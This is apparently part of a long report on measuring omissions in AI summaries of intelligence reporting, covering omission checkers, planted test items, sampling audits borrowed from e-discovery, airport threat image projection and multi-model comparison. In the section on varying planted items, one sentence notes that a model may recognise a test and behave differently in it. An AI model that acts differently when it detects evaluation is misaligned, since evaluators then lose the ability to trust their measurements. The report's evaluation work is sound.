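An intelligence agency can use the rubric to write down a requirement. For the commander in the earlier example, graders might decide first whether the fact would change the alert level this week, and then whether leaving it out would remove a warning of attack. By those criteria the fuel lorries are critical, but the official who follows grain exports would need a different rubric. The kappas come from models grading medical details, so an agency would have to measure how well its own analysts agree. If two analysts using the rubric disagree on a third of the reports, the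 requirement probably needs rewriting before anyone uses it to test a summariser.

### Learning importance from past summaries

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) had a model learn importance from clinicians' past choices of what to include, rather than defining it in a written rubric. The study used 5,000 hospital admissions, each with many notes and a clinician's summary of the stay. The summaries were written before language models were widely used. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes by whether its content appeared in the summary, and a smaller model learned to predict those labels.

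For a new patient, the small model ranks every sentence in the record by how likely a clinician would have been to use it. A language model then checks the top 100 against the machine-written summary and flags any it can't find as possible omissions. This costs 3 to 13 cents a summary, about a sixth as much as having a language model rate every sentence, and the number of checks stays at 100 however long the record is.

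For each of 25 patients, two clinicians reviewed the ten possible omissions ranked highest by OmitEHR and the ten ranked highest by a method in which a language model judged importance. They did not know which method had produced each one. At least one clinician confirmed 141 of OmitEHR's 250 as meaningful omissions, compared with 83 of the other method's 250. Both clinicians confirmed 71 of OmitEHR's and 17 of the other method's.

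These figures show how often a flag is right, but not how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because measuring that would have required the clinicians to read every record in full. Some omissions never reach the check, since the top 100 sentences included only about half of the sentences whose content clinicians had used. The clinicians also saw a machine-written explanation beside each possible omission, and the review included no items known to be wrong, so they may have confirmed too many omissions.

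OmitEHR is closer to intelligence work than the consultation study, because it condenses many notes by many authors. Agencies also have the data to train a similar model. Under Directive 206, analysts cite their sources in endnotes, so decades of finished products show which reports they used. A model trained on these products would learn past analysts' judgment, including what they tended to overlook. If analysts rarely cited reports about a particular group before it carried out an attack, the model would learn to rank such reports low. It would also be poor at recognising a warning of something new, because no earlier summary contains anything similar. An agency could use the learned ranking alongside a written rubric and look closely at the reports on which the two disagree.

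### Changing one fact in the source

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) checks whether a summary includes a single fact by changing that fact in the source and measuring how the change affects the probability that a language model assigns to the summary, rather than by asking a model directly.

Suppose a report says that a frigate's crew loaded live missiles. The checker changes "live missiles" to "fresh food" and leaves the rest of the report alone. If the summary mentions missiles, the model should now find the summary less likely. If the summary leaves out the cargo, the change should make little difference:

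dependence = log-probability of the summary given the original source − log-probability given the altered source

Both log-probabilities are averages per token. A low dependence suggests that the summary omits the fact. Because a single replacement might be unusual, the researchers average over up to three replacements.

The researchers tested the method with four open models on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, one with a given fact and one without it. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen summary without the fact gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen summary with it, so 0.50 is chance. The method scored 0.76 to 0.83 across the four models, while the best rival method, which checked whether the summary implied the fact, scored 0.64. When the researchers shuffled the replacements so that they no longer matched the fact, scores fell almost to chance.

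The method performed worse when the researchers controlled for wording. Rephrasing a fact without changing its meaning also shifted the probabilities. After they subtracted that effect, AUROC fell from 0.71–0.78 for a single replacement to 0.59–0.62. The two ranges come from slightly different sets of pairs, but that doesn't explain a drop this large. Part of the signal reflected shared wording, so the method might work worst on summaries that reword their sources heavily, as condensed intelligence summaries usually do.

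The method also needs someone to supply the fact, so it could replace the third step of the pipeline, where the model looks for each fact in the summary, but not the first two, which decide what to look for. Each source excerpt in the test was at most 3,500 characters, about the length of one or two reports. An agency running an open model on its own computers has the practical advantage of access to token probabilities, which the method needs and many commercial services withhold.

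### From one consultation to 400 reports

All of these methods become harder to use as the sources grow. The pipeline checked about 38 facts per consultation and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. If each of 400 reports contained five facts, it would have to check 2,000, about 53 times as many. With the same error rate per fact and independent errors, it would wrongly flag about 77% of complete summaries (1 − 0.973⁵³). The calculation is crude, and a stricter definition of "critical" would lower the figure, but a check that works on a single conversation can't simply be applied to a day's reporting.

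Intelligence sources contain more facts than a medical conversation, and a summary leaves out most of them on purpose. Most of what a doctor and patient discuss belongs in the note, so a missing fact is often an error. A checker of intelligence summaries has to find the few wrong omissions among thousands of right ones, so the importance grade matters far more than it did in the medical study.

An agency could measure this with its own deletion experiment. Analysts would complete a set of summaries by hand, delete one critical item from a copy of each, and give the checker both versions. But estimating the false-alarm rate would take a lot of analyst time. Fox and colleagues used 112 complete notes, and the plausible range around their 2.7% estimate was still 0.9% to 7.6%. At 13 hours of reading for each set of 400 reports, 100 complete summaries would take one analyst about 1,300 hours,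 or eight months of full-time work. Writing several summaries of the same reports would reduce the reading, but would give less evidence of how well the checker works on different days.

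## Planting known items: tests with content the tester has inserted

Most of those 1,300 hours would be spent finding out what each day's reports contain. A tester who writes a key item and puts it among the reports only has to check whether it reaches the summary, and doesn't need to know what else the reports contain. Planting therefore works on this morning's reporting, which has no answer key. It also tests the summariser itself, while a deletion experiment tests whether a checker can spot a gap.

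### How to plant an item

Suppose the reader wants to know whether a neighbouring army is preparing to attack. A tester might add, at the end of a report on provincial health spending, that the hospital in a border town has ordered ten times its usual stock of blood plasma. The test then has five steps.

1. Two analysts agree that this reader would need the item. If they disagree they drop it, because a summariser that leaves out an unimportant line has done its job.
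2. The tester puts the item into a report that matches the others in format and style, and records its place in a log that the summariser can't read.
3. The tester runs the summariser with the same prompt, settings and length limit as on a working day.
4. A person reads the summary and marks the item as present, partly present or absent.
5. The tester deletes the item and the test summary. If a reader is waiting for that day's product, the tester runs the summariser again on the clean reports.

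### On a copy or in the live system

The safest way is to copy the day's 400 reports to a separate system and plant the item there, so no reader can receive it. But the test then covers only the parts of the process that the tester has copied. If the search software drops every report without a military keyword, the plasma order never reaches the model, and a test that starts from the selected reports won't reveal that.

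In a live test, the tester files the planted report where collectors file theirs, and it goes through the same translation, filtering and editing as real reports. If the system works, the summary will contain a false sign of attack that someone may act on. The report may also have entered another agency's database or set off an alert, and a correction might not reach everyone who saw the report.

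An agency could reduce the risk by attaching to each planted item a hidden identifier that its publishing software blocks, and by having a named officer confirm before publication that the item has been removed. It would still do better to test on a copy of the whole process, including its filters, and run live tests only on the stages before any analyst or reader sees the text.

### Summary of a Haystack

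Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) ran the fullest experiment of this kind in *Summary of a Haystack*. They had language models write all the documents, so they knew where every planted fact was.

The researchers began with a topic, such as three students discussing an exam. A model divided it into about nine subtopics, such as managing stress, and wrote about seven "insights" for each. An insight was a specific fact, such as that one student uses the meditation app Calm for 15 minutes each morning. A model then wrote about 100 documents of roughly 750 words, each built around a random selection of insights, and every insight had to appear in at least five of them. They made ten such collections, averaging 93,000 tokens, with 92 questions in total.

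A summariser received a question about one subtopic and the number of bullet points to write, and had to cite its documents. An AI judge gave each insight a coverage score of 100, 50 or 0 for full, partial or no coverage. The citation score was the F1 of the documents cited against those that really contained the insight. The joint score combined them:

joint score = sum of (coverage × citation F1) over all insights ÷ number of insights

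In the researchers' example, a summary fully covers one insight with a citation F1 of 0.29, half covers a second with an F1 of 0.73, and misses a third. Its coverage score is the average of 100, 50 and 0, which is 50. The joint score multiplies each insight's coverage by its citation F1 before averaging, so it is the average of 29, 36.5 and 0, which is 21.8.

Two professional annotators wrote ten summaries, with up to two hours for each, and averaged a joint score of 56.1. The best system, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 44.6. The researchers used the answer key to give the annotators and Gemini only the relevant documents, which is help that no analyst would get. When given the whole collection, Gemini scored 37.8, Claude 3 Opus 18.0 and GPT-4o 11.4.

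The human annotators led overall because they scored higher on citations. On coverage alone, Claude 3 Opus scored 81.4 when given the relevant documents, while the annotators scored 74.5. The AI judge overrated machine summaries by about five points on average, so the true difference in coverage may be smaller, but the experiment doesn't show that the annotators omitted less.

When the researchers gave Claude 3 Opus a random sixth or so of each collection, it still scored 56.5 on coverage, probably in large part because facts were repeated across documents. A fact in six of 100 documents has a 66% chance of appearing in a random 16, while a fact in only one document has a 16% chance. The researchers also instructed the annotators to look for insights that recurred. The test contains no facts that appear in only one document, so it doesn't measure whether an intelligence summary would include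 a warning from a single report, which is a harder case.

Laban and colleagues list other simplifications. Their documents don't refer to or contradict each other, or follow events over time. The summariser also didn't have to decide how many facts to include, because the prompt gave the number.

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) used a smaller version of the task, with about 20 documents per question. The best joint scores were 31.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30.7 for OpenAI's o3. GPT-4o scored 23.9, against 43.4 in the original test when it had only the relevant documents, so the two tests differ in difficulty and the lower scores aren't evidence of decline since 2024. When the same instructions arrived in pieces over several turns, GPT-4o fell to 10.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 24.9. If analysts build up their requests in a chatbot, the tester should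 also give the instructions in pieces.

Others have reused the original collections to compare methods. In *Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (2025), an expert ranked summaries that a small Llama model produced by four methods. Summaries written from a selection of documents ranked first, and those built by merging partial summaries ranked last. But merging improved coverage of neglected speakers in the parliamentary debates, so an agency would have to test it on its own material.

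### Why a needle is easy to find

In a simpler test, which Kamradt introduced in 2023, the tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long text (the haystack) and asks the model a question about it. This test no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. In *HISA* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 was almost perfect at every text length and needle position tested. A vendor could truthfully quote such a result for a summariser that omits half of what an analyst needs.

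In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the needle is easy to find partly because it is unrelated to the surrounding text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes it as distinguished by "its clear irrelevance to the rest of the passage", and *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) counts this among the reasons why the test is a poor proxy for real tasks. The model is also given a question that specifies what to look for, whereas a summariser that has to report signs of an attack isn't asked specifically about plasma.

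Scores fall when the surrounding text resembles the needle. *Logic Haystacks* (Sileo, 2025) tested whether models could find the evidence for a contradiction among statements that looked much like it. Performance was already breaking down at 128 clauses (about 1,600 tokens, or two to three pages). In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), most of the drop in scores came when hard, similar-looking distractors filled the first 10% of the haystack, and adding more made little further difference. Most of a day's intelligence reports on one country resemble each other, so a test with unrelated filler would overstate the system's performance.

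The wording of a planted item also matters. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the NoLiMa benchmark, which avoids shared words between needle and question. For example, one needle places a character next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is who has been to Dresden. The plasma order is similar, because a model has to connect hospital supplies with casualties to recognize the warning.

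A dull item can also be left out because the model rates it as unimportant. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) examined which facts remain as summaries get shorter. For medical trials, details such as the study design and whether the result was statistically significant appeared mainly in the longer summaries. Statistical significance is dull to read about, but it can determine whether a doctor should act on the trial.

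### Varying the planted items

A tester who plants only striking items at the top of the source reports will learn little. There are at least four ways to make the plasma order easier or harder to include in the summary.

| Feature | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Position | First of the 400 reports | Report 200 |
| Repetition | Five reports, each in its own words | One report |
| Source type | Clear English from an established source | Rough translation from a new source |
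| Prominence | First line, with a comment that it may mean war | Last line of a report on health spending |

The weak position differs between models, so the tester can't assume where it is. In *Summary of a Haystack*, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 47.1 when the relevant documents came first, 38.9 when they came last and 37.9 in random order. GPT-4o did best when they came last, scoring 24.1 against 13.8 and 11.4 for the other two orders. Newer models may be less sensitive to position. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that reasoning models have shown low position bias, and *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) found that the order of a few news articles typically changed a summary's score for shared words by less than 0.02. But that score has the same weakness as BERTScore, and a few articles are a far shorter input than 400 reports.

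To isolate the effect of position, the tester can plant the same item at the start, middle and end of the source reports in three separate runs, much as Ma rearranged the same articles. Three positions and two versions of each of the three other features make 24 combinations. With three items for each combination, the test needs 72 items.

The tester can also split a warning between reports. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, inserted invented facts into Balzac's novels and questioned four models about them. When the facts formed a single paragraph and the text filled the model's capacity, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 recovered 99% of them, but Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 68%. When the researchers scattered ten facts, ChatGPT-5-mini found all ten when they lay near the two ends of the text and none when they clustered around the middle. The very small p-value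 they report for this contrast comes from one run of each arrangement, and ten answers from one run aren't independent, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the pattern is worth testing for.

Their results on prompts are a reason to test with the exact prompt used in daily work. An instruction not to make anything up, which an intelligence agency would very likely want, cut ChatGPT-5-mini's recovery of facts at full capacity from 89% to 72%. It barely changed recovery for the other three models. The questions allowed a model to answer that it didn't know, so the effect on a summary could differ.

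A tester can also plant two reports that contradict each other. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) includes a version in which one of two planted facts conflicts with general knowledge, and models have to cite the planted text as evidence. An agency could plant two reports with different counts of the same convoy and check whether the summary mentions both counts.

The agency should write its own items and keep them as private as its answer keys. Developers already train models on synthetic tasks of this kind. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026), for example, describes training questions that a model gets wrong if it misses any one piece of scattered evidence. Items that resemble such tasks may therefore overstate a system's ability. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

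### How many items are enough

Ten out of ten sounds convincing, but a system that misses 26% of such items would still carry all ten about one time in 20 (0.74 to the tenth power is 0.05). The usual 95% upper limit on the miss rate, when *n* planted items all arrive, is:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Items planted | Items missed | 95% upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 26% |
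| 10 | 1 | 39% |
| 59 | 0 | Just under 5% |
| 93 | 1 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | 0 | Just under 1% |

The summariser in the running example, which drops one key item in five, would pass a ten-item test about one time in nine.

Breaking results down into subgroups requires more planted items. If all 72 items from the design above appear in the summaries, the upper limit on the miss rate is 4.1% overall but 11.7% for the middle of the pile, because each position has only 24 items.

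Planting 59 items at one a day takes about two months, and a model update in the sixth week would restart the count. Planting six a day, each in its own run over the same day's reports, would take ten days, but the limits would be somewhat optimistic because those runs aren't fully independent. Annotators in Summary of a Haystack took about four minutes per summary, so marking 60 summaries would take about four hours.

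These limits describe items like the planted ones. Fifty-nine military movements carried without a miss provide no limit for hospital orders.

### Crowding out real items

Planting all 59 items in one fixed-length summary would save time but spoil the test, because the planted items would compete with the real ones for space.

Suppose the example summary has room for 16 items, and the tester adds four to the 20 real ones. If all 24 are equally likely to be included, the summary will contain on average 2.7 planted items and 13.3 real ones. Coverage of the planted items is then 0.67, although the system covers 0.80 of the real items on an ordinary day. If the planted items are more striking than the real ones, all four may be included, leaving room for 12 real items. The test result would be perfect even though coverage of the real items had fallen to 0.60.

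Deleting the planted sentence from a finished summary doesn't restore the real items it displaced, so the test would leave the reader with a less complete summary. Running the summariser again on the clean reports avoids this. Comparing several runs with the planted item and several without it would also show what it tends to displace.

With one planted item in a run, there are 21 items for 16 places in the summary, and the real items lose less than one place on average. Laban and colleagues avoided this crowding by asking for as many bullet points as there were insights, but an agency with a one-page limit can't do that.

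### Airport screening as a working precedent

Airports already plant test items during routine baggage screening. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener spots it, the software displays a message that the threat was fictional. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they resume work.

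*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at a European airport found 88% of the threats projected into X-ray images of baggage. The researchers then had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images and found that 34% looked unrealistic. Sometimes the object seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun lay on top of a small purse, an implausible hiding place. The researchers conclude that the 88% likely overstates detection of real threats, because unrealistic images are probably easier to spot. They consider the scores sound for comparing screeners, because people who do well on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test. Planted reports are likely to have the same strength and weakness, so they are better for comparing two summarisers than for estimating how much either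 one omits.

The images looked unrealistic 65% of the time when the software projected a threat onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of the time when it projected one into a packed bag. Cluttered images gave the software more plausible places to put the object. For the same reason, a tester should hide most planted items in long reports that cover several subjects, but put a few in short reports to test those too. To check realism, the tester can mix planted reports with real ones and ask analysts who haven't seen any of them to pick out the fakes. If the analysts do better than chance, the planted reports need rewriting.

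Projection may also keep screeners alert. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detect a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searching for a rare letter T among Ls missed fewer Ts when the researchers added known targets with feedback. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the known targets matched the kind being sought.

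The people who adjust a summariser's prompt learn from each test run, even though the summariser usually doesn't, so the final test should use kinds of planted item that they didn't use for tuning.

Projection measures only how well a screener reads an image. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, US officials also run covert tests in which role players try to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. After covert tests in September 2015, the inspector general reported failures in technology and procedures as well as human error, according to the record of a US House hearing. Similarly, an agency that plants items only in the model's input does not test its filters or editors.

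The American programme's records were also incomplete. In *Aviation Security* (2016), GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that airports had failed to send some of their projection results to the national database in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014, which limited how officials could use them. If intelligence offices log their planted items just as patchily, or don't record which version of the model they tested, their agency won't be able to tell whether an update has made the summaries worse.

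## Sampling audits: what reading a random part of the reports can show

Somebody has to read the source reports to find real items that a summary left out, because planting shows only what happens to items that a tester wrote. A sampling audit limits that reading to a random part of the reports.

In the faster of the audit's two forms, software draws a random sample from the list of uncited reports, and an analyst reads each one for key items that the summary lacks. In the slower form, an analyst picks a few finished summaries at random, reads all the source reports behind each one, and writes a list of facts before looking at the machine's text. For the example summary, the faster form might take two hours, enough for 60 reports at two minutes each. The slower form takes more than 13 hours per summary, but it also catches items that the model dropped from reports it cited.

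### Sixty of the 340 uncited reports

Four of the 340 uncited reports hold a missing key item. A sample of 60 has a 60 ÷ 340 chance, or 17.6%, of including any particular one of them. The chance that it includes at least one of the four is:

1 − (280 × 279 × 278 × 277) ÷ (340 × 339 × 338 × 337) = 0.54

The fraction is the chance that all four are among the 280 reports the analyst doesn't read. Nearly half of such audits would therefore find nothing wrong with a summary that lacks a fifth of its key items.

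| Uncited reports read | Analyst time | Chance of reading one given item | Chance of reading at least one of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 minutes | 2.9% | 11% |
| 60 | 2 hours | 17.6% | 54% |
| 179 | 6 hours | 53% | 95% |
| 323 | 10.8 hours | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The formula used earlier for planted items also applies when a sample contains no missed key items. If the analyst finds none in 60 reports, the 95% upper limit is 4.9% of the uncited reports, or about 17 of them. (An exact calculation for a pile this small gives 15.) The summary carries 16 key items, so if each of those 17 reports held one more, its coverage would be 16 ÷ 33, or 0.48. A clean sample of 60 therefore can't rule out that the summary missed about half of the key items.

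These figures hold only if the analyst recognises every key item in the sampled reports. An analyst who misses half of them has an 8.8% chance of catching a given item and a 31% chance of catching at least one of the four. For the same analyst, the upper limit after a clean sample doubles to 9.7%, or 33 reports.

### The elusion test

Lawyers have used this kind of audit for years. In US civil cases each side must hand over the documents that bear on the dispute, and in a large case software sets most of the collection aside unread. Lawyers call the discarded part the null set and the share of it that is relevant the elusion rate.

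The idea comes from factory quality control. Roitblat (2007), in *Search and Information Retrieval Science*, proposed drawing a random sample from the null set and accepting the search only if the sample contains no relevant document. If one turns up, the lawyers revise the search and draw a fresh sample. The sample size depends on the confidence they want and the highest elusion rate they will tolerate:

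sample size = log(1 − confidence) ÷ log(1 − highest tolerable rate)

For 98% confidence and a rate of 2%, that gives 194 documents. Roitblat had good reason to distrust searchers' own impressions. He recounts a 1985 study of a train accident case in which the lawyers believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents but had found about 20%. One side had written "the unfortunate incident" where the other wrote "disaster", and nobody had thought of all the variants. The wording of source reports from different services could easily vary as much.

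Courts took up the test. In *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* (2018), a drug-pricing case, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois required the company to sample the documents that its keyword search had not returned. The company objected to the cost but gave no evidence of what it would be. The court specified 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, which requires about 2,400 documents from a large collection. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes the profession's "odd fixation" with the exact figure, 2,399. For a pile of 340 reports, the same standard would require reading 298.

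A more elaborate protocol comes from the same court's order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). An expert reviews 3,000 documents in one mixed batch, without knowing where any of them came from: 500 that the review had marked relevant, 500 that human reviewers had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded. The parties scale each result up to the size of its group and estimate recall, the legal counterpart of coverage:

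recall ≈ relevant documents found ÷ (found + wrongly rejected by people + excluded by the software)

The order treats an estimate of 70% to 80% as consistent with a good review, but the number alone is not decisive. The parties must also consider whether the missed documents are new and important or merely repeat what they already have. A federal *Validation Protocol Order* (2020) in a later case follows a similar procedure.

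An analyst who knows that every report in front of him is a reject will expect to find nothing, and mixing in some cited reports removes that cue. The mixed batch can also reveal items that are missing from the summary even though it cites the reports containing them. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, warns that a sample of unreviewed documents alone can overestimate recall. A sample of uncited reports alone has the same problem, because it misses items lost from cited ones.

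### What a low rate hides

The elusion rate in the example is 4 ÷ 340, or 1.2%. Lawyers sometimes agree to stop searching when the rate is below 2%, so the example summary would pass. But the rate is low mainly because key items are rare. A summary that cited 60 reports and included none of the 20 key items would have an elusion rate of only 5.9%. An agency should convert the rate into an estimated number of missing items and compare that with the number the summary includes.

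A patent case, *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, shows the same problem with real documents. In March 2023 Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 emails its search had excluded and found two relevant ones, a rate of 0.08%. The court's special master used that rate to estimate that the excluded set, which had by then grown to 662,502 emails, held about 530 relevant ones. That is roughly ten times the 54 documents the redone search had just produced. Because the estimate rests on only two finds, it is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70 to 2,000.

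The other side then asked for one more keyword search, which returned 28 documents, all relevant and none of them in the sample. The special master took this as a sign that the mass of irrelevant email had skewed the test, and called the low rate potentially "misleading". But the sample was working properly. It was far too small to be likely to include any of the 28, since a random draw of that size would miss them all about 89% of the time.

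### Measuring each result or trusting a tested method

Lawyers still argue about whether such a test proves anything about one particular review. Grossman and Cormack (2021) argue in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that it proves little. They say that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents may reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success, and that recall was invented to compare methods. Similarly, doctors choose an antibiotic because trials show that it works, and a patient's lower temperature the next day is a good sign but doesn't prove a cure. Grossman and Cormack also insist on blind review, because a reviewer who can guess how a document was previously coded will tend to code it the same way.

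Earlier in the dispute, Roitblat took the other side. He compared a method's trial results to a turkey cooked in a laboratory, which "may not be a good indicator of its taste when served from your kitchen". A method that did very well in trials might still fail on an unusual collection or if used carelessly.

An intelligence agency is in a better position than either side in a one-time lawsuit, because it produces a summary every day and can audit the same system repeatedly on real reporting. Repeated audits measure how well the method works under the agency's own conditions. They don't certify any single day's summary, which Grossman and Cormack say a sample can't do.

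They also point out that when several stages each lose something, the losses multiply. If keyword filtering keeps 70% of the relevant documents, software keeps 80% of those and human reviewers keep 75% of the remainder, the whole process keeps 42%. The sample, like the list of uncited reports, therefore has to come from everything that arrived.

Gronvall and Huber-Fliflet (2021), consultants who advise law firms, maintain that attorneys' review significantly improves what a machine has selected. Grossman and Cormack (2021) point to evidence that such screening raises precision but lowers recall. An analyst who tidies a machine summary may likewise remove a key item along with the clutter, so auditors should check the edited version that the reader receives.

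### How often reviewers agree

The assumption that an analyst misses half of the key items is close to what a check of lawyers' work found. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2010), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, studied the review of 1.6 million documents that Verizon carried out when it bought the telecoms company MCI. The review employed 225 attorneys and cost about $8.50 a document. Two new teams of five experienced reviewers read a random 5,000 of the documents without knowing the attorneys' decisions.

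Of the 488 documents that the original attorneys had marked relevant, one team found 49% and the other 54%. Across all documents, the teams agreed with the original attorneys 76% and 72% of the time, but a reviewer who rejected every document would have agreed 90% of the time, because most were irrelevant. The two teams agreed with each other on 70% of the documents, for a kappa of 0.24. The original attorneys' judgments were not a fully reliable reference, so some of the "missed" documents may not have been relevant.

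Auditors need to know whether such disagreement reflects opinion or error, because a second look can fix only errors. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, reread a sample of decisions that a senior lawyer had overturned in a TREC legal exercise. They judged the senior lawyer clearly right in nearly 90% of them, clearly wrong in about 5%, and arguably right or wrong in about 5%, though they had expected mostly borderline cases. Grossman had been the senior lawyer on one topic. She reconsidered ten documents that Cormack had disputed or found arguable, without seeing the earlier decisions, and fully confirmed her own ruling on five.

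That result is probably too optimistic for intelligence work, where more of the disagreement between analysts is likely to be real. A legal request comes with written guidelines, and whether an email mentions shredding documents is easier to settle than whether a fact would change a commander's decision.

Having two analysts read the same reports is a poor way to find omissions, because they would find more by spending the same hours on different reports. If each analyst independently misses half of the key items, two analysts who read the same 60 reports have a 13.2% chance of catching a given item. If they read 60 different reports each, the chance is 17.6%. Double reading a small part of the sample is still useful because it shows how much the readers miss, and the agency can then correct the limits for those misses. In the Verizon study, the two teams together found 72% of the original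 relevant documents. Independent errors would have given 76%, so the teams may have had a slight tendency to miss the same documents.

### Stratified samples

A plain random sample gives every report the same chance of being read. In a stratified sample, the analyst divides the reports into groups, by region, source type or priority, and reads a larger share of some groups. Suppose 40 of the 340 uncited reports concern a tense border, and the analyst reads all 40 plus 20 of the other 300. If any of the four missing items concerns the border, an attentive reader is certain to find it. If none does, the chance of finding at least one is 24%, compared with 54% for a plain random sample of 60. Stratifying helps only when the agency has guessed correctly where omissions matter or occur, so the sample should always include some reports from the groups nobody is worried about.

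The results need weighting before anyone adds them up:

estimated missing items = sum over groups of (uncited reports in the group × items found ÷ reports read)

Two finds among the 40 border reports count as two, but one find among the 20 others counts as 15, because each of those 20 stands for 15 reports. A single find in a thinly sampled group can therefore change the total a lot, which is a reason to also report each group separately.

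### Pooling over weeks

One day's sample is too small to give a useful rate, but samples from many days can be combined. Suppose an analyst reads 60 uncited reports on each of 20 working days, which is 1,200 reports and takes 40 hours. At the example's rate of omission, the audit would find about 14 missing items. That gives an estimate of four missing items a day, with a 95% range of roughly 2.2 to 6.7. If the summaries carry 16 items a day, the corresponding range for coverage is 0.71 to 0.88. Redoing ten whole summaries would give a slightly narrower range, about 5.5 points either side of 0.80, and would include losses from cited reports, but it would take 133 hours. Both ranges are somewhat too narrow if omissions cluster on particular days.

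Auditors can sample reports as they arrive. For documents that come in a continuous stream, EDRM's *Application of Sampling to E-Discovery Search Result Evaluation* describes taking one document, then skipping a random number before taking the next.

Even if the analyst finds no omissions in the month's 1,200 sampled reports, any one day's summary could still be incomplete. The upper limit on the omission rate would be 0.25%, or an average of 0.85 missing items a day. At that limit, with omissions scattered at random, 57% of the daily summaries would lack at least one item. As with planted items, the count starts again after a model update.

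Two minutes a report may be too short. Volunteers in a TREC legal exercise got through about 21.5 documents an hour, nearly three minutes each, and at that speed the month's reading would take 56 hours.

### Can sampling catch a rare warning?

One argument against sampling audits is that they are likely to miss a single critical omission. If one report in a year carries the only warning of an attack and the summary omits it, a daily sample of 60 has a 17.6% chance of including that report, and half that chance of catching the omission if the reader is inattentive. Pooling samples doesn't help, because there is only one report to find. According to Roitblat's own table, ruling out an elusion rate of one in 10,000 at 98% confidence requires a sample of 39,119 documents. Reading them would take about 1,300 hours, and a rate of one in 10,000 would still allow a dozen missed warnings among the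 124,000 reports that go uncited in a year. ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR* says that sampling becomes more burdensome as relevant documents become scarcer.

*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) describes a less laborious way to estimate how many relevant documents remain unseen, adapted from methods for estimating population size. It worked well in simulations. However, a commander who learns that an estimated three items are missing still doesn't know whether one of them is the warning.

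Roitblat argued in "FOMO and eDiscovery" that missing 20% of the relevant documents needn't mean missing 20% of the facts, since documents repeat each other. This is true of facts that appear in many reports, and an uncited report that only repeats what the summary already contains isn't an omission. The reply by Buchanan, Forrest and Webber (2019), in *FOMO and eDiscovery*, concerns facts that few documents mention. Software that learns from relevant documents favours similar ones. In their simulation of 300 facts, random selection needed about 10,500 relevant documents to include every fact in the median case. When they made the selection favour facts it had already seen, a set of that size typically lacked 70 of the 300 facts. They chose the strength of the bias arbitrarily, and Buchanan represents plaintiffs, who benefit when courts order more searching. The direction of the effect is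 still plausible, and a summariser that favours well-corroborated reports would produce it too.

The best argument for sampling is that a random draw gives an unusual report the same chance of being checked as any other, while software that ranks reports by likely importance may put it last every time. A month of audits can also show why the system leaves items out. If nine of 14 missing items came from rough translations, the agency has reason to suspect that the system would also miss a warning that arrived in one.

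Searching for similar reports after finding a missed one matters as much as the sample itself. In the neck-fan case, 2,397 random readings turned up two relevant emails, while one targeted search turned up 28. An analyst who finds a missed report about blood plasma can search the other uncited reports for hospitals, medical stores and leave cancellations within minutes. For the few subjects where a single omission would be disastrous, such as signs of an attack, it is safer to have someone read every report from the most relevant sources, which takes 80 minutes for forty border reports.

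## Comparing summaries by different models: studies of shared errors

A sampling audit covers only as many reports as an analyst has time to read. A second language model can read all 400 and write its own summary. The analyst then checks the points where the two summaries differ. This comparison reveals an omission only if the second model included what the first left out.

### The procedure

1. A second model, and perhaps a third, summarises the same source reports without seeing the first summary.
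2. Software or an AI judge splits each summary into separate facts and matches those that say the same thing in different words.
3. A person receives every fact that the first summary lacks, with a link to its source report, and decides whether it is a key item.

The models have to work separately because their answers converge when they see each other's. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had teams of models estimate quantities and then debate their estimates. The debate reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but barely changed the error its members shared.

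Facts that appear only in the first summary also deserve a look, since one of them may be invented.

### Keeping everything or taking a vote

Suppose three models summarise the reports and only one mentions the border hospital's plasma order. An analyst who receives everything that any model found (the union) will see the order, but software that keeps only what most of the models found will discard it.

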